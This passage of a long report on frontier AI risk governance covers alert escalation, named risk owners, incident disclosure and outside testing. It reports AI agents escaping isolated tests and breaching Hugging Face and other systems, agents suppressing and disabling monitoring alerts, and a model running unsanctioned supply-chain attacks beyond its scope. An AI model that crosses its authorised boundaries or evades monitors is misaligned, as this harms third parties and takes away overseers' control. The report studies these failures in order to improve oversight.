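| No violation | 99,990 | 100.0 |
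| Total | 100,000 | 109.9 |

About 9% of the alerts are real (9.9 of 109.9). A responder who knew nothing else would be right to expect any given alert to be false. The first ten alerts also have a 39% chance of all being false, which could teach a new team to dismiss the next one.

Alerts are worth investigating quickly even though most are false alarms, because an alert raises the chance that a job involved a violation from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11. Pausing the jobs that staff can't clear in time would also disrupt few innocent ones, at most 100 out of 100,000.

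A second, more careful check can remove most false alarms, as it does in OpenAI's filters for customers, but it will also miss a few more real violations. For the most dangerous work, a developer might reasonably skip the second check and accept more false alarms.

OpenAI's customer guide *Misalignment monitoring* explains that a flag means an agent's actions need review, and that the monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work. A flag therefore does not establish that anyone did something wrong. Whoever clears an alert should record the reason, and someone else should recheck a sample of cleared alerts. Otherwise, the developer cannot tell a false alarm from a real violation that a responder wrongly dismissed.

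### The cases of 2026

Four cases from 2026 show how such criteria would work in practice. In the most serious, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation in July left an isolated environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. They were trying to do well on ExploitGym, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* reports that they took test solutions from a production database.

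The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. The company disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI was not then monitoring every run in which models used tools.

The finding reached level 4 when the agents crossed the boundary of their environment, long before they reached Hugging Face. A rule to pause at that point would have prevented the breach if someone had noticed the crossing. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. Even if review had taken the full half hour, staff would have had over 29 hours left to act. The replay is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar attack, because OpenAI had already studied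 this one.

OpenAI agents also accessed a Medicare portal in June. The company knew of this in August but told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. This looks like a failure to notify as well as to detect. A rule requiring developers to notify affected organisations within 24 hours would have brought the warning forward to 1 September at the latest. Developers should notify them before working out whether the agent did any damage, because the portal's operator has logs that the developer cannot see.

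Anthropic's case shows how an incident can stay hidden when nobody thinks it is possible. Its evaluators told Claude models that they were in simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet available. The models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic found this while reviewing past evaluations in response to OpenAI's disclosure, according to Campus Technology. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, like Meta and Moonshot AI, reported its incidents months after they happened.

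An automatic alert for any outgoing connection from a supposedly isolated test would have escalated these cases on the first day. The alert should not depend on the model's judgement of whether its target is real, because one older Claude model kept attacking after identifying its target as probably real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic's review also suggests that every developer should search its old logs for similar incidents when another company reports a new kind.

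OpenAI's monitoring did much better on 20 September. During training, a model used a misconfiguration to reach the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until 1 October and cut them off from the internet.

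The alert arrived quickly, but the model still had internet access for up to 15 minutes and kept running while a person investigated. An automatic stop would have removed the wait for that investigation. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since adopted one, which halts the work if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This is better than the 30-minute rule for a boundary that a model never has a good reason to cross, because a person would have little to weigh up.

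### Standards for disclosure

Critics objected that OpenAI had disclosed its incidents too late, and the company promised clearer standards. It published them on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six cases. (Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.) The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited until it could combine several cases or add them to the documentation for a new model.

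Any employee can now flag a case, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate and publish it. OpenAI may publish before it has fixed the problem. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, including cases that may require telling third parties | None |

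According to Varghese in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have been on the track for larger investigations. The most serious cases therefore have no deadline, while a case of a model hiding a small mistake may have a six-day deadline. The EU Code instead sets its shortest deadlines for some of the gravest harms. Complex investigations take longer, but a developer can send a short first notice within days and the full account later.

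The dates of the six cases show how much difference the targets could make. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for several of them, from 25 May to 9 August. OpenAI published the earliest of these 114 days after discovery and the latest 38 days after. If the 12-day target had applied from discovery, OpenAI would have published the August case by 25 August. Detection can take longer than publication. The Indian Express dates one case, in which a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it, to October 2025. This appears to be one of the cases that OpenAI discovered the following May.

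The framework was tested early, when the model reached the internet on 20 September. OpenAI had published an account by 25 September, which would have met even its six-day target. One quick report does not show that OpenAI reports incidents quickly as a rule, but this one compares well with the Medicare case.

OpenAI has not finished two parts of its promise, which were to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and to work on ways to report incidents to the US government. No shared standard appears to have been published by early December. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, which might take up the work. For now, OpenAI's own staff choose which cases to publish. The company warns that the reports do not show how often misalignment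 occurs, so a month with few reports is not necessarily a safe one.

### Five findings on the scale

The findings below are invented. The worst plausible harm appears beside each level because the two labels lead to different decisions.

| Finding | Level and worst plausible harm | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| A tester argues that the model could spread malware through companies' customer-service agents. Nobody has tried it | 1, severe | Adds the scenario to the threat model within a week and sets a date for a test. The release goes ahead unless the argument undermines the safety case |
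| The model breaks into 3 of 20 fully protected products in an isolated test. The threshold is a 25% success rate | 2, catastrophic | Tells the risk owner within a day and holds the version with tools, because three successes cannot rule out a rate of 25% |
| In a simulated company with working defences, the model steals the records it was told to steal, then wipes the backups, which nobody had requested | 3, severe | Tells whoever decides on release the same day. Stops the release and any internal work in which agents have similar permissions |
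| An internal coding agent finds a password in a log and uses it to read a file on a supplier's server | 4, moderate | Pauses the agent within 30 minutes, tells the supplier within 24 hours, and checks every agent that can read the same logs |
| Criminals use a vetted customer's stolen account to write an exploit, then shut down a clinic's booking system for two days | 5, severe | Closes the account, suspends exploit work for customers with the same weak login rules, and helps the clinic. Lawyers check each reporting deadline the same day |

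The coding agent example shows how a finding can move down. Suppose staff learn 20 minutes into the review that the "supplier's server" was a replica inside the developer's test environment. The alert was false because the agent crossed no real boundary, so the run can resume. The agent still used a password nobody had given it, so the finding stays on file at level 2, and the team should test whether the agent would do the same on a live system.

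The clinic suffered harm and the model helped to cause it, so the incident keeps its level even if the criminals could have written the exploit with an open-weight model. That possibility does matter for the estimate of uplift. California's law would probably not require a report if nobody was hurt, since two days without bookings would cost far less than $1 billion. The EU Code might require one, depending on how badly the attack disrupted care.

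The 3 successes out of 20 are probably a stronger reason than the attack on the clinic to delay next week's release of a new model. The attack calls for a faster response, but the developer can fix the login rules in days. A model that may be able to break into a quarter of the world's protected software would need safeguards that the developer might not yet have.

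## Naming the people who own each risk

Under the escalation scale above, many findings go to a risk owner. A developer has to name that person before a finding arrives, or the staff who receive an alert will spend the first half hour working out who has the authority to stop the run.

ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, describes risk owners as individuals with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI developers and defines the owner as a person "personally responsible for the management of a particular risk". A chief executive already answers for everything a company does, so if the chief executive owns every risk, staff still don't know who is monitoring the risk that criminals will use the model for ransomware.

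### Four separate jobs

Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, borrow their structure from older industries such as banking and aviation. For a release review, that structure reduces to four jobs.

| Job | What the holder does | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Owning | Watches one risk, makes sure its safeguards work, and accepts or refuses what remains | A senior manager whose teams can change the model or its safeguards |
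| Advising | Examines the evidence and challenges the owner's conclusions | A chief risk officer with specialist staff, or a group of experts |
| Deciding | Weighs all the risks of a release against its benefits | The chief executive or a named delegate |
| Checking | Finds out whether the others followed the rules and whether the rules work | A board committee and auditors |

Campos and colleagues treat owning risks and making decisions as parts of the same management function. Separating them helps when a release carries several risks, because the owner of the cyber risk may accept it while the owner of the biological risk refuses, and someone then has to decide whether to release the model.

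Nobody should hold all four jobs. Suppose the head of a product has promised customers a Friday launch, and a bad test result arrives on Wednesday. If she held every job, she would assess the result, advise herself, approve the launch and later judge whether she had been right, and her promise could influence her at every step. Campos and colleagues therefore want the chief risk officer to own no risks. Without such an officer, they argue, deadlines and performance targets are likely to take priority over safety.

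A committee can advise well because its members notice different things, but it makes a poor risk owner because each member can assume that another is watching the risk. It is also slow. Suppose an alert arrives at night, and each senior manager independently has a 60% chance of answering within 30 minutes. A committee of five that needs three votes has a 68% chance of being able to act in that time, while an owner and a deputy who can each act alone have an 84% chance.

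Campos and colleagues recommend a senior committee for decisions about risk. A committee is compatible with individual ownership if it settles questions that affect several risks and each risk still has one named owner.

### What an owner needs

Every owner needs a deputy with the same powers who can act when the owner is asleep, is travelling or has resigned. The register should give both people's names, not just their job titles, because a post may be vacant on the day of an alert.

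The owner of a risk must have the authority to stop a run, a test or a release, not just to recommend a pause. They must be able to do so without asking the manager whose work would be delayed. Restarting should require the owner's agreement or a written decision by someone more senior.

The risk owner should receive test results unedited and at the same time as the product team. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at each level have reasons to pass on good news, so senior management may see only a small fraction of what it needs. If each of four levels of management passed on 70% of the bad news, to use an invented figure, the top would receive 24%. Alerts also need a route that the model cannot interfere with. According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it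 used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

The owner also needs a deadline for responding, such as one working day when testers have confirmed a dangerous ability. If the owner does not answer in time, the hold should stay in place. Otherwise, a release would go ahead whenever the owner was too busy to answer.

The risk owner should state in writing whether they accept the risk or refuse to. If the person deciding on the release overrules the owner, both should sign the record and give their reasons. A signed dissent protects an owner whose warning was right, and it makes overruling an owner a deliberate decision.

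Finally, someone other than the owner should set the limit that the owner applies. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it, as in aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Without such a rule, they want companies to set and publish their own limits. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' published frameworks and scored each below 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. A risk owner at such a company would have to set the limit while the product team waited for a decision.

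### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI describes its chain of command unusually clearly in an appendix to its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, can only make recommendations on safeguards and release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. That person can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it.

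This arrangement separates advising and checking from deciding, but the person who approves the launch also accepts the risk. No post in the appendix covers cyber risk alone. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year and may be reappointed, which gives them a reason to avoid annoying the people they advise. The short terms also make the group unsuitable as a risk owner, because every member could leave before a risk the group had assessed caused harm.

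At Anthropic, the role closest to a risk owner is the Responsible Scaling Officer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company's first policy included a commitment to appoint one, as did each later version up to 2.2. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions and makes sure the policy has enough resources. The chief executive and the officer receive reports on capabilities and safeguards, and share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

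Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer makes decisions or advises on them. An officer who did both and also checked that staff followed the policy would hold three of the four jobs. Anthropic partly addressed this problem by letting staff report breaches anonymously and promising a way to take complaints about the officer to board members.

According to Anthropic, version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the trust its own powers to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The governance section of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out the current division of duties.

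Google DeepMind and xAI have published much less. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without identifying them, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether these bodies advise or oversee. xAI has stated a plan for risk owners but gives few details.

| Company | What the public text identifies | Who decides on a release | Who can overrule that decision |
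|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Posts and bodies | The chief executive or a delegate | The board |
| Anthropic (policy before version 3) | Posts and bodies | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear; the board and the trust receive the reports |
| Google DeepMind | Unspecified bodies | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | A plan for owners | Unclear | Unclear |

None of the four arrangements, as described here, names an individual. There are good reasons to leave names out of a public document, since staff change jobs and an intruder who wanted a hacking model's weights could use the names to choose which account to attack. But there should be an internal list of names. An outside reviewer can ask to see it, pick one risk, and call the owner to find out whether they know about it.

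### The European duty

Signatories to the EU Code of Practice commit to defining who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company, and to giving those people enough resources. The Code separates responsibility for oversight, for ownership, for support and monitoring, and for assurance. Senior managers own the risks created by the work they run, such as research or product development. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run that work.

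OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is its public summary of the framework that the Code requires. The section on responsibility makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The section names no post responsible for owning or monitoring risks and refers readers to the older framework's appendix for further detail.

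Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI mentions a Head of Preparedness, a Head of Safety Systems and a Chief Information Security Officer only as people who may propose changes to the framework. Any of them could plausibly own part of the cyber risk. OpenAI may have told the EU's AI Office more than it published, so the gap in the summary does not prove a breach. Still, naming a legal entity shows who can be fined but not who responds to an urgent call at night, and a public summary could at least identify that person's post.

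### Scores for governance

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, grouped into four areas. Governance covers decision-making, advice, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency.

| Company | Governance score | Arrangement closest to risk ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | A Responsible Scaling Officer |
| G42 | 38% | A board of four executives, including the general counsel |
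| OpenAI | 35% | A chief executive who accepts residual risk |
| Microsoft | 25% | Senior executives with delegated authority over risk |
| Nvidia | 23% | Risk teams with authority to intervene |
| Amazon | 21% | Reports of crossed thresholds to three senior posts |
| Naver | 18% | Final decisions by the board or its risk committee |
| xAI | 16% | A plan for risk owners |
| Meta | 15% | A leadership team |
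| Google DeepMind | 12% | Unspecified governance bodies |
| Magic | 10% | An internal team that runs evaluations |
| Cohere | 7% | A chief scientist with authority delegated by the chief executive |

Microsoft had the highest score for risk ownership, at 75%. Nvidia and Anthropic each had 50%, and the other nine companies had 25% or less. Companies scored much better on explaining how they decide whether to proceed, with ten of the twelve getting at least 50%. A typical framework therefore explains how the company decides whether to launch but doesn't identify who monitors the risk before and after launch. Seven companies, including OpenAI, also scored zero for internal audit.

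A company that adopted the best provision from each of its rivals would score 75% for governance, while the median is 20%. The gap is larger than in any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because governance methods already exist. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, whereas nobody yet has a reliable way to measure some AI risks. If they are right, companies could fix much of their governance without waiting for research.

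The scores measure written commitments, so Google DeepMind's 12% does not show that nobody there owns cyber risk. SaferAI marked the companies against a standard it wrote itself, and a different standard might give less credit for adopting job titles used in banks. Anthropic's score is based on a policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The comparison between areas is more convincing than the ranking of companies, because it does not depend on small differences between them.

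Companies also have a legal reason to publish less detail. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Developers can reduce this legal risk by publishing the roles and their powers while keeping detailed deadlines in an internal plan that auditors can read.

### California's lawsuit

A court may soon consider who should have acted on a warning. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar cases. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs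 that its agents had escaped.

The best-known figure in the case comes from the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The count alone does not show how serious they were.

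OpenAI told CBS News that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem since the attack, citing technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and the new framework for reporting misalignment. He also said OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general, but the complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

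The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though courts can count violations differently. The orders and losing profits therefore probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. As of mid-November, the court had not ruled on any of the allegations.

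Bonta blames "an internal culture" that put growth before safety. The named defendants are two organisations, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. A claim about culture is hard to prove or refute, but the claim about missed signs depends on narrower facts, such as who received each sign, when, and what that person did. A company that named an owner for each risk and dated that person's answers could produce those facts, whether or not they helped its defence.

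### Arguments against named owners

A company could use a named risk owner as a scapegoat. It could make a middle manager responsible for cyber risk without giving them the power to delay a launch, and dismiss them after an attack. Senior executives would then escape blame for their own decision to launch.

This does happen, and it is a good reason not to name an owner who lacks authority. But leaving the risk without an owner does not protect junior staff, because a company looking for someone to blame can still pick the engineer who configured the test. A written record protects them better, because it shows if the owner asked for a delay and the chief executive refused. Campos and colleagues also recommend what aviation calls a "just culture", in which people can report problems without retaliation. Investigators in such a company would judge an owner by the evidence available at the time,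 and discipline only people who hid results or ignored a rule.

Owners may also become too cautious, because they may lose their jobs if they approve a release that goes wrong but usually lose nothing by delaying a harmless one. This gives them an incentive to always ask for another test, even if defenders urgently need the model. A bonus that depends on the launch would create the opposite incentive, which would be worse in a job that exists to refuse unsafe releases.

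Separating the owner from the person who decides reduces the harm from excessive caution. An owner who refuses should have to state which test result would change their answer, and the decider can overrule the refusal if no realistic test could produce that result. The board can review refusals as well as acceptances. If an owner has refused ten releases and later tests show that nine were well within the limit, that owner is probably using a stricter limit than the company set.

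The objection about collective judgement is harder to answer, because one person can miss what a group would notice, and dividing risks among owners can leave gaps between them. The Hugging Face attack involved a test environment, stolen credentials, a zero-day and the agents' own conduct. If a company had assigned each of these to a separate owner, all four could have done their jobs without anyone watching the whole attack path.

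Developers can narrow the gaps by assigning owners to harm scenarios instead of safeguards. The owner of "an agent escapes from a test and attacks a third party" would have to track every step, including those other teams control. Whoever decides on the release should own any risk that has no other owner, which gives that person a reason to assign it quickly. Advisers supply the collective judgement, and the owner has to answer their objections in writing. But advisers who have worked together for years may share the owner's blind spots, so outside auditors remain useful. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four outside evaluators deep access to its systems.

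These replies work only if the company gives the owner real power and protects the people who bring bad news. Without both, a named owner is probably worse than none, because staff and regulators will believe someone controls the risk.

### One entry in a risk register

A risk register is a continuously updated list of a company's risks and what the company is doing about them. Campos and colleagues suggest recording each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, and an action plan. They also suggest tracking two indicators for each risk. The key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model has become, and the key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. The register should state how well the safeguards must work at each level of danger. Their list has no field for an expiry date, reopening conditions or dissent, so the entry below adds them.

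This example continues the earlier ransomware scenario, and its people and numbers are invented. On 2 March, testers report that a model with tools raises a small criminal group's chance of exploiting a victim's server from 0.2 to 0.6. Without safeguards, that would add about $35 million of expected harm a year, which is above the company board's limit of $10 million. Karin Lindqvist, who owns this risk, gets the result at the same time as the product team. She puts the general release on hold the next morning.

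Twenty teams of practitioners then try to get past the safeguards, and five obtain the model's full help. If a quarter of criminal groups could do the same, the model would add about $9 million of harm, which is below the limit. But with only twenty teams, the true share could be as high as 46% (the 95% upper bound), which would raise the added harm to about $16 million. Lindqvist refuses to accept the risk, but writes that she would reconsider if a larger test put the upper bound below 28%, the share at which the added harm would approach $10 million.

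Engineers add a system that links related accounts. Forty new teams try, and three succeed. The upper limit on the success rate is now 18%, which corresponds to about $6.3 million of added harm, so Lindqvist is ready to accept the risk.

Joel Stern, who leads the advisory group, objects that the teams worked separately, whereas criminals sell one another methods that work. If someone published a reliable way past the safeguards, nearly every group could use it, and the added harm would approach $35 million. Lindqvist agrees about the danger but does not think it justifies a longer hold, because the company could withdraw the feature within an hour. She makes publication of such a method a condition for reopening the decision. Stern still disagrees, and his objection goes into the register.

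| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Small criminal groups use the model to exploit servers and install ransomware |
| Configuration | Version 4.1 with tools, general access, closed weights |
| Owner and deputy | Karin Lindqvist; Paul Moreau |
| Limit | $10 million of added expected harm a year, set by the board in January |
| Level before safeguards | $35 million |
| Level after safeguards | $2.6 million as a best estimate; $6.3 million at the upper limit |
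| Risk indicator | Chance of success at the exploit step, now 0.6 |
| Control indicator | Share of practitioner teams that get full help: 3 of 40, with an upper limit of 18% |
| Link between the two | At 0.6, the upper limit must stay below 28%. At 0.8, it must stay below 19% |
| Action plan | Moreau repeats the test each month with new teams and reports to Lindqvist |
| Dissent | Stern: separate teams cannot show what happens when criminals share a method |
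| Acceptance | Lindqvist, 30 March |
| Release decision | Ana Reyes, the chief executive's delegate, 30 March, after reading the entries for the other risks |
| Expiry | 28 June. Without a new signature, only vetted defenders keep access |
| Reopen at once if | Someone publishes a reliable way past the safeguards; the exploit step rises above 0.6; the estimated number of criminal groups passes 150; the company adds tools or widens access; anyone confirms a ransomware attack that used the model |

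The condition about criminal groups is there because the $6.3 million upper limit accounts only for uncertainty about how many teams would get through. It is still based on the original guess of 100 groups. With 150 groups, the same calculation gives about $9.5 million, which leaves almost no margin.

On 11 May, a method that works for most users appears on a public forum while Lindqvist is on a flight. Moreau switches off the exploit features for general users 40 minutes after the first report and tells Reyes afterwards. The acceptance of 30 March no longer applies, so the features stay off until engineers have blocked the method, new teams have tested the fix and Lindqvist has signed a new entry. The old entry stays in the register, with Stern's objection beside Lindqvist's signature.

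## What outside testers and auditors add

Risk owners rely mostly on evidence from their own company, which usually wants to release the model. Outsiders cannot see which tests the company skipped, so even an honest company will struggle to convince them with this evidence. Outside testers can check whether the model is as capable as the company says and whether its safeguards work. Auditors can check whether the company followed its own procedure.

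### What an outsider can check

A developer has reasons to underrate or overrate a model's hacking ability, because a high rating brings expensive duties but also advertises the model to security customers. In Astra's case, outside tests supported the claim of a large improvement. OpenAI reports that in Irregular's tests, Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's average success rate was 59%, up 32 percentage points. The tests support the Critical rating less strongly, because no attack succeeded on a fully hardened target.

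Outsiders' attacks are especially useful for testing safeguards, because a developer may have trained its model on attacks similar to the ones it tests with. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, tried to hijack Astra with prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an agent reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% against Astra and 27% against Sol.

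In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 15 would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 44% chance against the older model. That chance fell by a factor of about 14 in OpenAI's test but only about 3 in Gray Swan's. The two tests used different attacks, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason to prefer the outside figure when estimating residual risk.

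To check a company's procedure, an auditor needs dated documents, such as the threshold as it stood before testing, the standard for safeguards and the signed decision. With those documents for Astra, an auditor could establish whether the controls OpenAI imposed in August met a Critical standard the company had already written down. The tests by Irregular and Gray Swan could not establish this, because nobody can check a company's procedure by testing its model.

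### Two tests with opposite results

OpenAI and AISI both tested whether Astra would attack something outside its assigned task when the task was very hard. OpenAI concluded that Astra was much better behaved than Sol, while AISI found the reverse. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe AISI's test. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on.)

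| | OpenAI's decoy test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The hardest problems in the ExploitGym benchmark | 100 invented hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed |
| Target outside the task | Planted services in the surrounding test system, which held a second copy of the answer | Open-source projects on what looked like the internet |
| Limits on the task | Partly unstated; the model should know to leave the decoys alone | A list of networks in scope, which did not include the internet |
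| Cyber filters | Not blocking anything | Off |
| What counted | A substantial attack on a decoy | An attempt to get malicious code into an outside project |
| Astra | 0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% (56% in OpenAI's first announcement) | 6.3% |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra legitimately solved 1.3% of the decoy test's problems, which requires at least 75 runs. If none of 75 independent runs included an attack, the true attack rate in that test was probably below 4%.

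The two tests gave Astra different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI designed its test after the Hugging Face attack, in which agents attacked the systems around their task to get the answers. The company says it did not train Astra on decoys of this kind, but its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned to leave test systems alone but not other people's software.

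Part of the increase in AISI's test may reflect greater skill, because some runs ended when the model got stuck at an earlier stage and used up its budget. A more capable model would reach the last stage more often even if it were no more willing to attack. OpenAI's decoys also took considerable effort to break into, but Sol was evidently able to mount a substantial attack on them.

Clearer instructions also greatly reduced attacks. AISI took the ten scenarios that had most often produced attacks and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. With so few runs, the true rate under the clearer instructions could be from about 2% to 20%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports a rate of 29.2%, which came from the less explicit instructions. Its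 title fits the four attacks under the clearer instructions better.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs under the original instructions. The test software always replied with a generic message telling the model to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval. Developers can fix part of this problem without retraining the model, for example by having the software that runs unattended agents refuse such requests or pause until a person replies.

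The main limitation of AISI's test is that another AI model simulated everything Astra saw, and Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real. It sometimes argued for attacking because they were not real. But it also attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the errors it claimed to find in the simulation did not exist. Souly and colleagues think Astra's awareness that it might be in a simulation may have caused some of the attacks, but still find the behaviour concerning because Astra broke its instructions whether or not the target was real.

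AISI's earlier results add weak evidence that Astra did not attack mainly because it recognised the simulation. When OpenAI released Astra, its system card reported that the model had attacked in 60 of 499 AISI runs (12%). AISI then made the simulation more realistic, which should have lowered the rate if Astra had attacked mainly for that reason. Instead, the rate in AISI's final report was 29.2%. The evidence is weak because AISI also changed other parts of the test.

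Both results can be correct. OpenAI's zero shows that Astra left two kinds of decoy alone under unusual conditions, and AISI's 29.2% shows that it did not always leave a different target alone. A reviewer should reject a general claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope, and should require isolation and monitoring that would work even if Astra went beyond that scope. Neither figure estimates how often Astra would attack strangers in ordinary use. AISI designed its scenarios to provoke the behaviour and turned off the filters that OpenAI uses to block it.

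OpenAI disclosed the disagreement by including AISI's early results in its system card. On 9 September, six days after the release, it also added a warning that finding no failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as good news about Astra may be a warning sign.

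### Who can test, and what they can stop

The arrangements below differ most in whether the tester has any power over the release. The EU row summarises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Access and time | Who sees the result | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of Astra | UK government researchers | A pre-release version with filters off and its written reasoning visible; limited time | OpenAI published a summary at launch, and AISI published its full report 25 days later | No. AISI is a research organisation, not a regulator |
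| OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, over longer periods | OpenAI, and the public through later reports | Not under the terms that ITPro describes |
| EU enforcement powers, since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office, or independent experts it appoints | Documents and access to the model, including source code; no standard test period | The Commission, under confidentiality rules | Yes. The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

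The four evaluators working with OpenAI have different tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

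All of these tasks concern how the model itself behaves. As ITPro reports them, none involves attacking the filters as a criminal would or checking whether OpenAI followed its release procedure. Based on that report, the agreements do not provide an outside check on misuse by customers.

The Commission has the strongest powers, including fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act does not require developers to get its approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so the Commission may learn of a problem only after customers have the model.

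The US framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities is meant to be used before release. When officials completed it in August, talks on the next steps were under way, according to Stanciuc. The framework is voluntary, so testers get only the access and time each company agrees to, and a bad result cannot legally block a release. A developer that takes part could promise in advance not to release the model until it has answered the findings in writing, so that a bad result would at least hold up the release.

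The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and other companies signed in September, calls for an outside auditor. OpenAI says its agreements with the four evaluators support its commitments under the accord. But an evaluator who studies a training run does a different job from an auditor who checks whether managers followed the rules, and OpenAI needs both. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor's objection would not legally block a release.

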